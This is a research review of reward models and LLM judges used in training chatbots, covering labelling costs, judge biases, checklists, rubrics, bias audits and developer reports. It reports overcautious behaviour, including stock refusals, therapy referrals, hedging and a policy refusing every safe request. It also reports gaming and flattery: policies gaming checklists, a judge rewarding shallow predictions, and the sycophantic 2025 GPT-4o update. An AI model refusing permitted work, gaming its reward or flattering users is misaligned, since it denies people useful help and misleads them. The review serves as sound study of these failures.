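The team also tested what each step contributed, using the first round only. Filtering new data with language models alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human checking improved it by 2.3. A separate test compared ways of working for the annotators:

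| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good response needs | 1.1 |
| Also search, code and language models | 3.2 |

Human labels were therefore valuable mainly when people had the means to check the answers. People working without language models agreed with the checked labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone agreed on 75% and 63%, while language models guided by similar human-checked examples agreed on 93% and 84%. These figures somewhat favour the team's method, because its own annotators produced the checked labels.

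The human labelling was not very expensive. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That implies around 100,000 labels for $10,000 to $70,000, although some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. A team that downloads the model benefits from this labelling without paying for it.

Its reinforcement learning results weaken the case for a general lineage effect. The Llama-based reward model raised a Qwen policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 40.0 to 52.3, while a smaller reward model from the Qwen family raised it from 40.0 to 50.2. An older Skywork reward model built on Llama lowered a Llama policy's average from 33.2 to 31.6 but improved the Qwen policy.

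These runs differ from the Tulu runs in two ways that could explain the conflict. The team took its training prompts from the same pool as its preference data, so they were similar to the prompts the reward model had been trained on. The benchmarks also measured chat quality, whereas the Tulu average included maths and factual knowledge. A team with unusual prompts should expect worse results than the Skywork figures, and would learn more from a short trial run than from either paper.

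### Judges compared with reward models

An LLM judge needs no training data, and it improves whenever someone releases a better model. On RewardBench 2 in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5 as a judge, against 84.1 for the Skywork model. Gemini was much better at maths (89.8 to 77.6) but much worse at detecting off-topic responses (80.5 to 98.4).

Judges that reason at length before giving a verdict do especially well when the answers they judge are objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting and 70.3 by default, while the Skywork model scored 80.0. General models have improved considerably since then, so these comparisons probably understate what a current judge can do.

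An LLM judge's accuracy can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Frick and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two well-known judging prompts and asked it to pick correct answers over incorrect ones. It was right 68% of the time with one prompt and 59% with the other. A developer who writes a prompt for a new goal can't know in advance how well it will work, and needs some human labels to find out.

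Judges also have consistent biases. Many favour a response because of its position, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) runs each comparison twice with the order swapped and averages the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. *RightDiff* (2026) describes plain judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no set procedure. Earlier research also found that judges favour their own text, which is a problem if the judge and the policy come from the same model family.

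Coarse ratings are a problem for training. Malik and colleagues asked judges to rate responses from 1 to 10, and the judges often gave several responses the same score. GRPO learns from differences between the rewards for several responses to one prompt, so if they all get an 8, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge produces ties, as well as how often it is right. A reward model that outputs a decimal number rarely has this problem, although many small differences between its scores may be meaningless.

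### Checklists

Developers can make a judge more precise by splitting one broad question into several narrow ones. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge.

The large model first writes a checklist for each prompt. It is given several responses of varying quality, lists the ways a response could fail, and turns them into weighted yes-or-no questions. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The judge then scores each response from 0 to 100 on every question. It does this 25 times, and the scores are averaged. For questions that code can answer, such as whether a word appears in the text, the large model also writes a small program to check.

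The researchers sampled two responses per prompt from the policy, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some checklist item, and trained the policy on them with DPO. They repeated this using two published reward models to choose the better response, and again using the same judge without the checklist. FollowBench figures give the percentage of responses that met every constraint, and the last two columns show scores corrected for style or length.

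| Who chose the better response | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting policy) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only method that improved scores on all five benchmarks, including IFEval. They did best on prompts with several explicit requirements, but the Skywork reward model was better on general chat.

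The paper's title is broader than this result. The experiment tested two published reward models, including a first-generation one from Skywork, but none trained on comparisons of this policy's outputs. Language models did most of the grading. The researchers also didn't try PPO or any other method that trains the policy directly against the scorer, so the results provide little evidence of how checklists hold up under long optimisation.

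The comparison between the judge with and without a checklist is more convincing because everything else stayed nearly the same. In the translation example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a good translation and a string of gibberish in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the gibberish 0.

In early experiments, the policy sometimes gamed the checklists by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers had to add a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly. The method is also a poor guide to safety, with 71.4% accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench against 93.0% for Skywork. Grading the responses was slow, taking 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, while training the policy took about three hours. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the grading time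 to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

### Rubrics

A rubric works like a checklist, and results depend heavily on who writes it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares several kinds of rubric on three general reward-model benchmarks. A Skywork reward model averaged 90.3, and a judge without a rubric averaged 87.0. When a model wrote its own rubrics from a prompt, the average dropped to 78.5. The paper's method, which learns its rubrics, averaged 87.2, barely better than using no rubric. Badly chosen criteria seem to lead a judge to worse decisions than its overall impression would.

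The averages combine categories with opposite results. The learned rubrics scored higher than the Skywork model on RewardBench 2's precise instructions (81.9 versus 64.1) but lower on safety (72.4 versus 96.7). Skywork had trained on a dedicated set of safety preferences, the kind of data that rubrics were supposed to make unnecessary. A team could reasonably use both, with rubrics for requirements that a user spells out and a reward model for everything else.

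### Judges as training rewards

Benchmarks for judges have the same weakness as benchmarks for reward models. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives an example from a simulated lunar lander. The researchers wanted it to land on the left, a requirement missing from the usual hand-written reward, and had an LLM judge compare written descriptions of pairs of flights. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of test pairs. In training, the lander crashed every time. An untrained lander almost always crashes, so the judge had to decide which of two crashes was better, and the researchers hadn't tested it on such pairs.

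Better descriptions of the flights partly fixed the problem. Nearly all successful landings were then on the left, compared with about half under the hand-written reward. But only 27% of flights landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect. Training with the judge instilled a goal that nobody had written into the reward, which is the main attraction of using a judge, but it was still a poor way to teach landing itself.

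A judge much larger than the model it scores can still be gamed. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter judge rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for predicting what would happen next in a simulated household. The judge gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the situation.

Human annotators sometimes agree with LLM judges, though. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four LLM judges and human annotators compare a policy before and after reinforcement learning. A majority of the judges favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of pairs and the original in 13.3%. For the human annotators, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. The annotators called far more pairs a tie, but when they had a preference, they chose the trained policy about as often as the judges did. The test was small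 and the annotators weren't experts.

None of these experiments compares a judge with a reward model trained on human comparisons of the same policy's outputs. *RightDiff*, from November 2026, makes one of the broadest comparisons so far, training one Qwen policy on preferences from two published reward models, GPT-4o's ratings, checklists and rubrics. But a team could use any of these signals without collecting human labels of its own.

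## Audits of what reward models have learned to reward

A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy but doesn't show why the model scored one response above another. To find out, researchers edit one feature of a response, keep the rest fixed, and measure how the score changes. If padding raises the score, for example, the model rewards length.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested their summarisation reward models on edited summaries. Labellers improved summaries with the smallest edits possible. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When an edit instead swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while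 people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

### Length

Some of this bias may come from the labels, since people also favoured shortening edits about 8 percentage points less often than edits in general. But the reward model's gap was about 20 points. People and the reward model favoured edits at almost the same rate overall, so if more than about a tenth of the edits shortened the summary, the reward model must have favoured the other edits more often than people did. It seems to have given higher scores for length itself.

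The bias appeared even though Stiennon and colleagues had tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. After the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before.

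### Formatting, jargon and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to chat answers. The researchers took 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions because rewriting can also make other changes, such as smoothing a clumsy sentence. Three people judged each pair. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges.

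Formatting had the largest effect. The reward models favoured the list version in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for the padded version in the length test. But people liked the lists just as much, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of pairs. In the training data, when only one of two responses had list formatting, that response was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. The reward models appear to have learned a preference that people share. A developer who thinks chatbots use too many lists would need to change the instructions to labellers.

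For jargon and vagueness, however, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The training labels favoured the response with jargon only slightly, 54.4% of the time, so training seems to have turned a weak pattern into a strong preference. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

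The test of flattery and agreement used questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". People chose the flattering answer about half the time, reward models slightly less often, and LLM judges in roughly 75–85% of pairs. The reward models were therefore the safer choice on this feature, which matters because flattery can reach users, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Despite their similar overall rates, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, though some of that is probably noise because each majority came from three votes. The test used single questions, so it doesn't show whether reward models favour answers that give in when a user argues back.

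### Scores for single words

Researchers can also test every possible answer if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten published reward models score every token in their vocabularies, between 128,000 and 256,000 each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, while one by the same developer built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

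Some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people. The Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, among words for killers and massacres. The Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from last, among fragments of computer code.

The researchers compared the scores with rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The comparison is rough because the volunteers were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a different question. "Black people" is also a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score need not mean hostility. But when the researchers searched one model for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" was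 among the results for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. This suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group.

Christian and colleagues suspect that training caused this, because the harmful responses that labellers reject mention these groups unusually often. They couldn't test this explanation because developers document their training data poorly.

### Values inherited from the base model

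*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the split between love and freedom. The study used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two kinds of value: agency, such as success and skill, and communion, such as love and friendship. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest or best thing and half about the worst. On the positive versions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative versions. The effect was medium-sized. For the greatest thing, the ten top-scoring words in the Gemma-based models included, on average, five about communion and none about agency. In the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 for communion and 2.3 for agency.

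The same difference already existed in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before any instruction tuning. The researchers also inverted the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that the logarithm of the ratio between any two language models' probabilities can be read as the reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted this reward by each word's probability to keep out junk that neither model would write. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 and a Llama 3 model, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

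In the experiment most useful to developers, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical comparisons with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' values narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000.

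Custom reward models are unlikely to avoid this, since the story task used at most 20,000 human choices and HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 pairs. However, the threshold isn't general, because the comparisons covered ordinary chat, and a smaller set aimed at the values in question might work faster. The experiment also trained only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the base model than full training would.

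### Labels the reward model doesn't follow

An audit can also check a reward model against its own training data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, with 435 million parameters, from before and after its makers added 160,800 pairs from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness to the training data. The model's ranking matched the human label on 57% of these pairs before the addition and 74% after it, so the later version still ranked 26% the other way.

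The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label each response as helpful or not and harmless or not. It gave both responses the same labels in 73% of pairs. The last column shows how often it agreed with the human label in the remaining pairs.

| Ranking before and after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label both times | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
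| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with most of the labels that the reward model contradicted, so many of those labels may be wrong or arbitrary. But the two models could share a bias, and nobody asked people to judge the disputed pairs again. Still, a 26% disagreement rate is not alarming, because labellers in the Reddit project disagreed with each other about as often, and a reward model that reproduced every label would have memorised the errors too.

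Training on the new comparisons also corrected a serious fault. The model had scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text with otherwise similar features. Afterwards, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. Its bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

Tone still had some influence. When a language model rewrote a sample of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tested, only positivity of tone had a statistically significant effect. If the rejected response became more positive, the odds that the reward model would misrank a pair it had previously ranked correctly rose by 12%.

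### Attempts at repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original preferred response as the winner, so they needed no new human judgements. After further training, the reward models' rate of disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and average RewardBench scores barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not overvalued either feature and the extra pairs overcorrected them. Developers therefore need to measure how much people like a feature before training a reward model against it.

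The *DynaCF* method (Liu, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) changes how much each existing pair counts, without adding new pairs. It uses fixed rules to make versions of each preferred response with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. During training, it measures how much these edits change the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. Suppose the lead is 1.0 for the original and 0.6 for the plainer version. The shift is 0.4, so the pair's weight in the loss drops from 1 to 0.6. The weight drops further if the plainer version loses to the rejected response, but never below 0.1.

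The researchers trained Qwen3 reward models of two sizes on HelpSteer3. The first three results columns show accuracy on RM-Bench, where the worse response in each hard pair looks more polished.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
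| 8 billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.0 |

Accuracy on hard pairs improved substantially, but guessing would score 50%. The repaired smaller model no longer gets most of these pairs wrong because of polish, but it is still unreliable on them. The larger model improved less, and hardly at all on RewardBench 2.

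When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned which shortcuts it will rely on, so weights calculated at that point pick out the wrong pairs. The method also tests only the preferred responses, although polish in a rejected response can distort the comparison just as much.

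### Reward models and toxicity classifiers compared

Toxicity classifiers flag harmless text that names a minority group or uses African-American English. To see whether reward models have a similar problem with dialect, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used a set of rules to translate RewardBench items into African-American English and tested 17 reward models. Accuracy fell by four points on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the models. In one item, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly favoured a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that gave the PIN when the exchange was in African-American English.

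All 17 models also scored mainstream versions of the responses higher than the translated ones. On pairs written by people, however, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African-American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from one part of the translation process as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have given lower scores for odd sentences as well as for dialect. The test on human-written pairs was also limited, because its texts came without a prompt.

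Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found similarly mixed results in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to each problem, with only the dialect of the problem changed. Eight showed a significant preference, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the scores favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African-American English for logic and planning. When the models instead scored single words as answers to the "greatest thing ever" question, words found only in dialect texts scored higher than words found only in standard English. Single-word scores can therefore favour a different dialect from whole-text scores, so the low scores for identity groups should also be interpreted with caution.

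Errors in a toxicity classifier are easier to find than errors in a reward model. The classifier measures one thing and its known errors are mostly in one direction, so a list of harmless sentences that mention different groups will expose many of them. A reward model combines many qualities in one score, and a longer or more formal answer may deserve its higher score. Auditors therefore need human judgements of the same edited pairs of answers to tell whether the model is wrong. A fault in one kind of task can also disappear or reverse in another.

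Errors in reward models are often easier to correct than errors in off-the-shelf classifiers, mainly because developers usually have the reward model's weights, whereas users of a service such as Perspective API can't retrain it. If a reward model favours long or elaborate answers, developers can collect comparisons in which the shorter or plainer answer is better and retrain it, provided the new labellers don't share that bias.

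Developers can also combine reward models with classifiers. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs: a toxicity score, the response's length, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The models' scores for predicting human choices rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But better predictions don't necessarily mean less bias. If labellers favour long answers, giving the model the response's length makes that preference easier to learn.

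### From scores to trained behaviour

Most of these audits test only the reward model, without training a policy on it. Christian and colleagues, for example, argue that the values a reward model inherits will carry over into language models trained on its scores, but their evidence is which words score highest. The KL penalty and the policy's starting probabilities also affect what it generates, and PPO can't use the score of an answer that the policy never samples.

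The size of a bias matters as well as its direction. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 points for list formatting would make the best policy favour the list version of an otherwise equal answer by about 7.4 to 1, while a bonus of 0.002 would make almost no difference. A reward model found to favour lists in 89.5% of pairs could have a bonus of either size.

Auditors can test only the features they think of, while a policy in training may find others that the reward model rewards. In this literature, only length has been measured in both the reward model and the policy. Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model's length bias and how much longer the policy's summaries became. Developers could check a policy for other features by counting lists, compliments or mentions of particular groups in its outputs before and after a short training run.

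## Reports from working systems

Several developers have published accounts of the rewards behind their chatbots, including what the work cost and what went wrong. These accounts describe problems that small experiments miss, but they can't isolate causes because developers usually change the labels, prompts and training method together between versions. Developers also have little reason to pay for a second version that differs only in the scorer. None of the companies discussed here trained the same chatbot against an off-the-shelf classifier for comparison.

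### Two assistants from 2022

For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. Each prompt had four to nine responses, which gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million overlapping comparisons. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the supervised and reinforcement learning stages for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, the model it started from. That figure excludes experimental runs and the contractors' pay.

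Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the reward model accounts for only part of that preference. Giving GPT-3 a carefully written prompt reduced the figure to 71%, and training on example answers written by labellers improved GPT-3 further before reinforcement learning began.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. A larger KL penalty didn't fully fix this. Mixing in more training on ordinary text worked better, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and some reading tests.

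Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the instructions to labellers. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging because they had asked labellers to reward humility. They had also told labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The finished model usually obeyed harmful requests, which a reward model trained on helpfulness-first rankings would encourage.

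Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and, separately, about 44,000 for harmlessness, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own staff only about 63% of the time.

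An early version of Bai and colleagues' assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. To collect the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but saw few examples of thoughtful answers to difficult requests, and stock refusals and referrals scored very well. The policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the training data while its helpfulness scores still had room to improve. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

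In this case, accurate labels could still produce a bad assistant, because the crowdworkers were answering the wrong question. An off-the-shelf toxicity classifier has a similar tendency to favor bland refusals.

The project also included a fairly well-controlled test of on-policy data. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first model's comparisons came only from the earliest assistant. The second model's were an even mixture from that assistant, best-of-N sampling and policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Some of the benefit may have come from more skilled crowdworkers rather than newer responses, because the researchers think the crowdworkers probably got better at the task as the project went on.

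New data didn't make the scores reliable, though. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the earliest assistant's replies but only 67% between replies from the later policies, and improvements in its scores during training didn't match the improvements crowdworkers reported.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta collected far more data for its open-weight chatbot. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons. Lambert estimated in 2026 that each comparison costs a dollar or more, so a similar dataset would cost at least $1.4 million. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and switched to each new version of the chatbot to keep the data on-policy.

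Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In tests, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The tags therefore mattered, since an unsafe response to an untagged prompt could easily be scored on helpfulness alone.

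Meta then compared its reward models with two published ones and with GPT-4 as a judge. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the human choice. Meta did not report GPT-4's results on the public datasets.

| Scorer | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 55.0% |
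| GPT-4 as judge | 58.6% | 58.1% | – | – |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 65.2% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

Meta's models had an advantage in the first two columns because the test pairs came from the same batches as their training data, with the same guidelines and chatbots. SteamSHP-XL similarly did best on the dataset released by its own developers. The comparison on the public datasets wasn't neutral either, because Meta had added public preference data to its training mixture.

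GPT-4 came closest to Meta's models on Meta's data, even though Meta prompted it only to choose the better answer and didn't include the guidelines that the annotators had followed. Including them might have narrowed the gap.

The accuracy figures look low partly because many pairs were close in quality. On helpfulness, Meta's model matched 80.7% of choices that annotators had marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". The table supports the claim that a custom reward model fits its own task better. It doesn't show how the scorers would have performed as training signals, since Meta didn't train Llama 2 against the published models.

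More accurate reward models didn't reliably produce better policies in the RewardBench 2 training runs. This gives reason to doubt Meta's earlier expectation that, all else equal, a more accurate reward model would directly improve a chatbot.

To check for over-optimisation, Meta also tracked scores from a more general reward model trained on public preference data, and found that they did not diverge from those of its main reward models. The check was useful but weak, because the main reward models had also learned partly from public data and could have shared the general model's errors. Model judges rated Llama 2 more favourably than people did. GPT-4 preferred the latest Llama 2 to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred Llama 2 in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the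 difference.

One setback came from the training method, and a better scorer might not have prevented it. The third version of Meta's chatbot became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on the best outputs of the second version, and reported that the problem eased when later versions also learned from the best outputs of all earlier ones.

### Separate rules for separate faults

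A single preference score doesn't show why one answer beat another. DeepMind tried to make some of the reasons explicit for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web, by writing 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Participants tried to make the chatbot break a specific rule, then marked whether it had.

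The researchers trained a "rule model" on these yes-or-no judgements. It reads a conversation and a rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. This classifier learned from the developer's own labels for its own chatbot, so it was not off-the-shelf. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the average rule score plus the score from a reward model trained on comparisons, each rescaled so that neither dominated just because its numbers were larger. Simple programs added rewards for valid and concise replies.

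In experiments with parts of the system, training only on the preference score made people like the chatbot's answers much more, but the chatbot also broke the rules more often. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts, and using both worked best. When participants tried to make the final system break a chosen rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

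Sparrow remained weak on insults, stereotypes, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect participants from upsetting material. Web searches sometimes returned convincing support for a bad answer. Many of the people who compared answers had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke them. In that case, the part of the reward based on comparisons would have favored some answers that the part based on rules penalized.

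OpenAI later replaced much of this human labelling with a language model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts with a problem in human comparisons of replies about self-harm. Some annotators had favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Correcting such mistakes usually means collecting or relabelling data.

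Their method breaks a safety policy into short statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model answers yes or no to each statement, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ. The total reward adds these numbers to the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness:

total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

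A small program chooses the weights w so that, in each pair of example responses, the one that ranks higher under the policy scores at least one point more than the other where possible. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 0.2 and a preachy one 0.5, and the grader gives them a 5% and a 95% probability of being judgmental. A weight of −2 on that probability changes the totals to 0.1 and −1.4, which puts the polite refusal 1.5 points ahead. Because there are only about 20 weights for each type of response, fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

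The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves to refine the grader's prompts. A language model generated the examples for fitting the weights, and the written policy determined how they were ranked. For comparison, experienced annotators rated four responses to each of roughly 6,700 safety prompts, and OpenAI trained an ordinary reward model on these ratings and its existing helpfulness data.

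The first two results columns below come from researchers who judged responses without knowing which model wrote them. The last column comes from an automatic test on unsafe requests that users had sent to a public chatbot.

| Reward | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Free of unsafe content, automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
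| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into a single, equally weighted score, on which the rules get 97.1 and the human data 91.7. A developer more worried about unsafe answers could reasonably choose the human data, because the model trained on it gave far fewer of them in the automatic test. That test used the same kind of yes-or-no grading as the training reward, but two other automatic graders also rated the model trained on human data safer.

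After training, the researchers found another fault in the human dataset. The first policy trained with it refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the safe prompts in the training data included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model saw three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, it made refusing a safe request score almost as well as answering it. The researchers replaced one of the poorer responses to each safe prompt with a refusal and trained again. The table shows the corrected version.

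Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from how OpenAI chose the responses to compare. The two versions also used different example answers in the supervised stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. In an experiment with a smaller policy, OpenAI added the rules to the overcautious reward model and refusals of safe requests fell by about 16 percentage points, so developers can benefit from rules without discarding their human comparisons.

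The method depends on the accuracy of its grader. On the 518 labelled responses, the smallest grader was right about 44% of the time and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, about 94%. With a poor grader, the method could easily be worse than a conventional classifier. Mu and colleagues also expect it to be harder to use for qualities such as how good an essay is, which are difficult to split into yes-or-no statements.

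### The GPT-4o update

Adding a signal to a reward can weaken the influence of existing signals. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

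OpenAI believes that the changes together reduced the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It didn't publish how much weight each signal had, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the existing reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If user feedback has 10% of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.7 points higher overall, but at 40% the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

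The update passed most of OpenAI's checks:

- Its automatic tests of capability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically identify flattery.

OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts. But its user trials measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model rewarded for thumbs-ups should do well in such a trial even if the ratings don't reliably reflect what is good for users. The trial therefore provided little independent evidence about the new reward.

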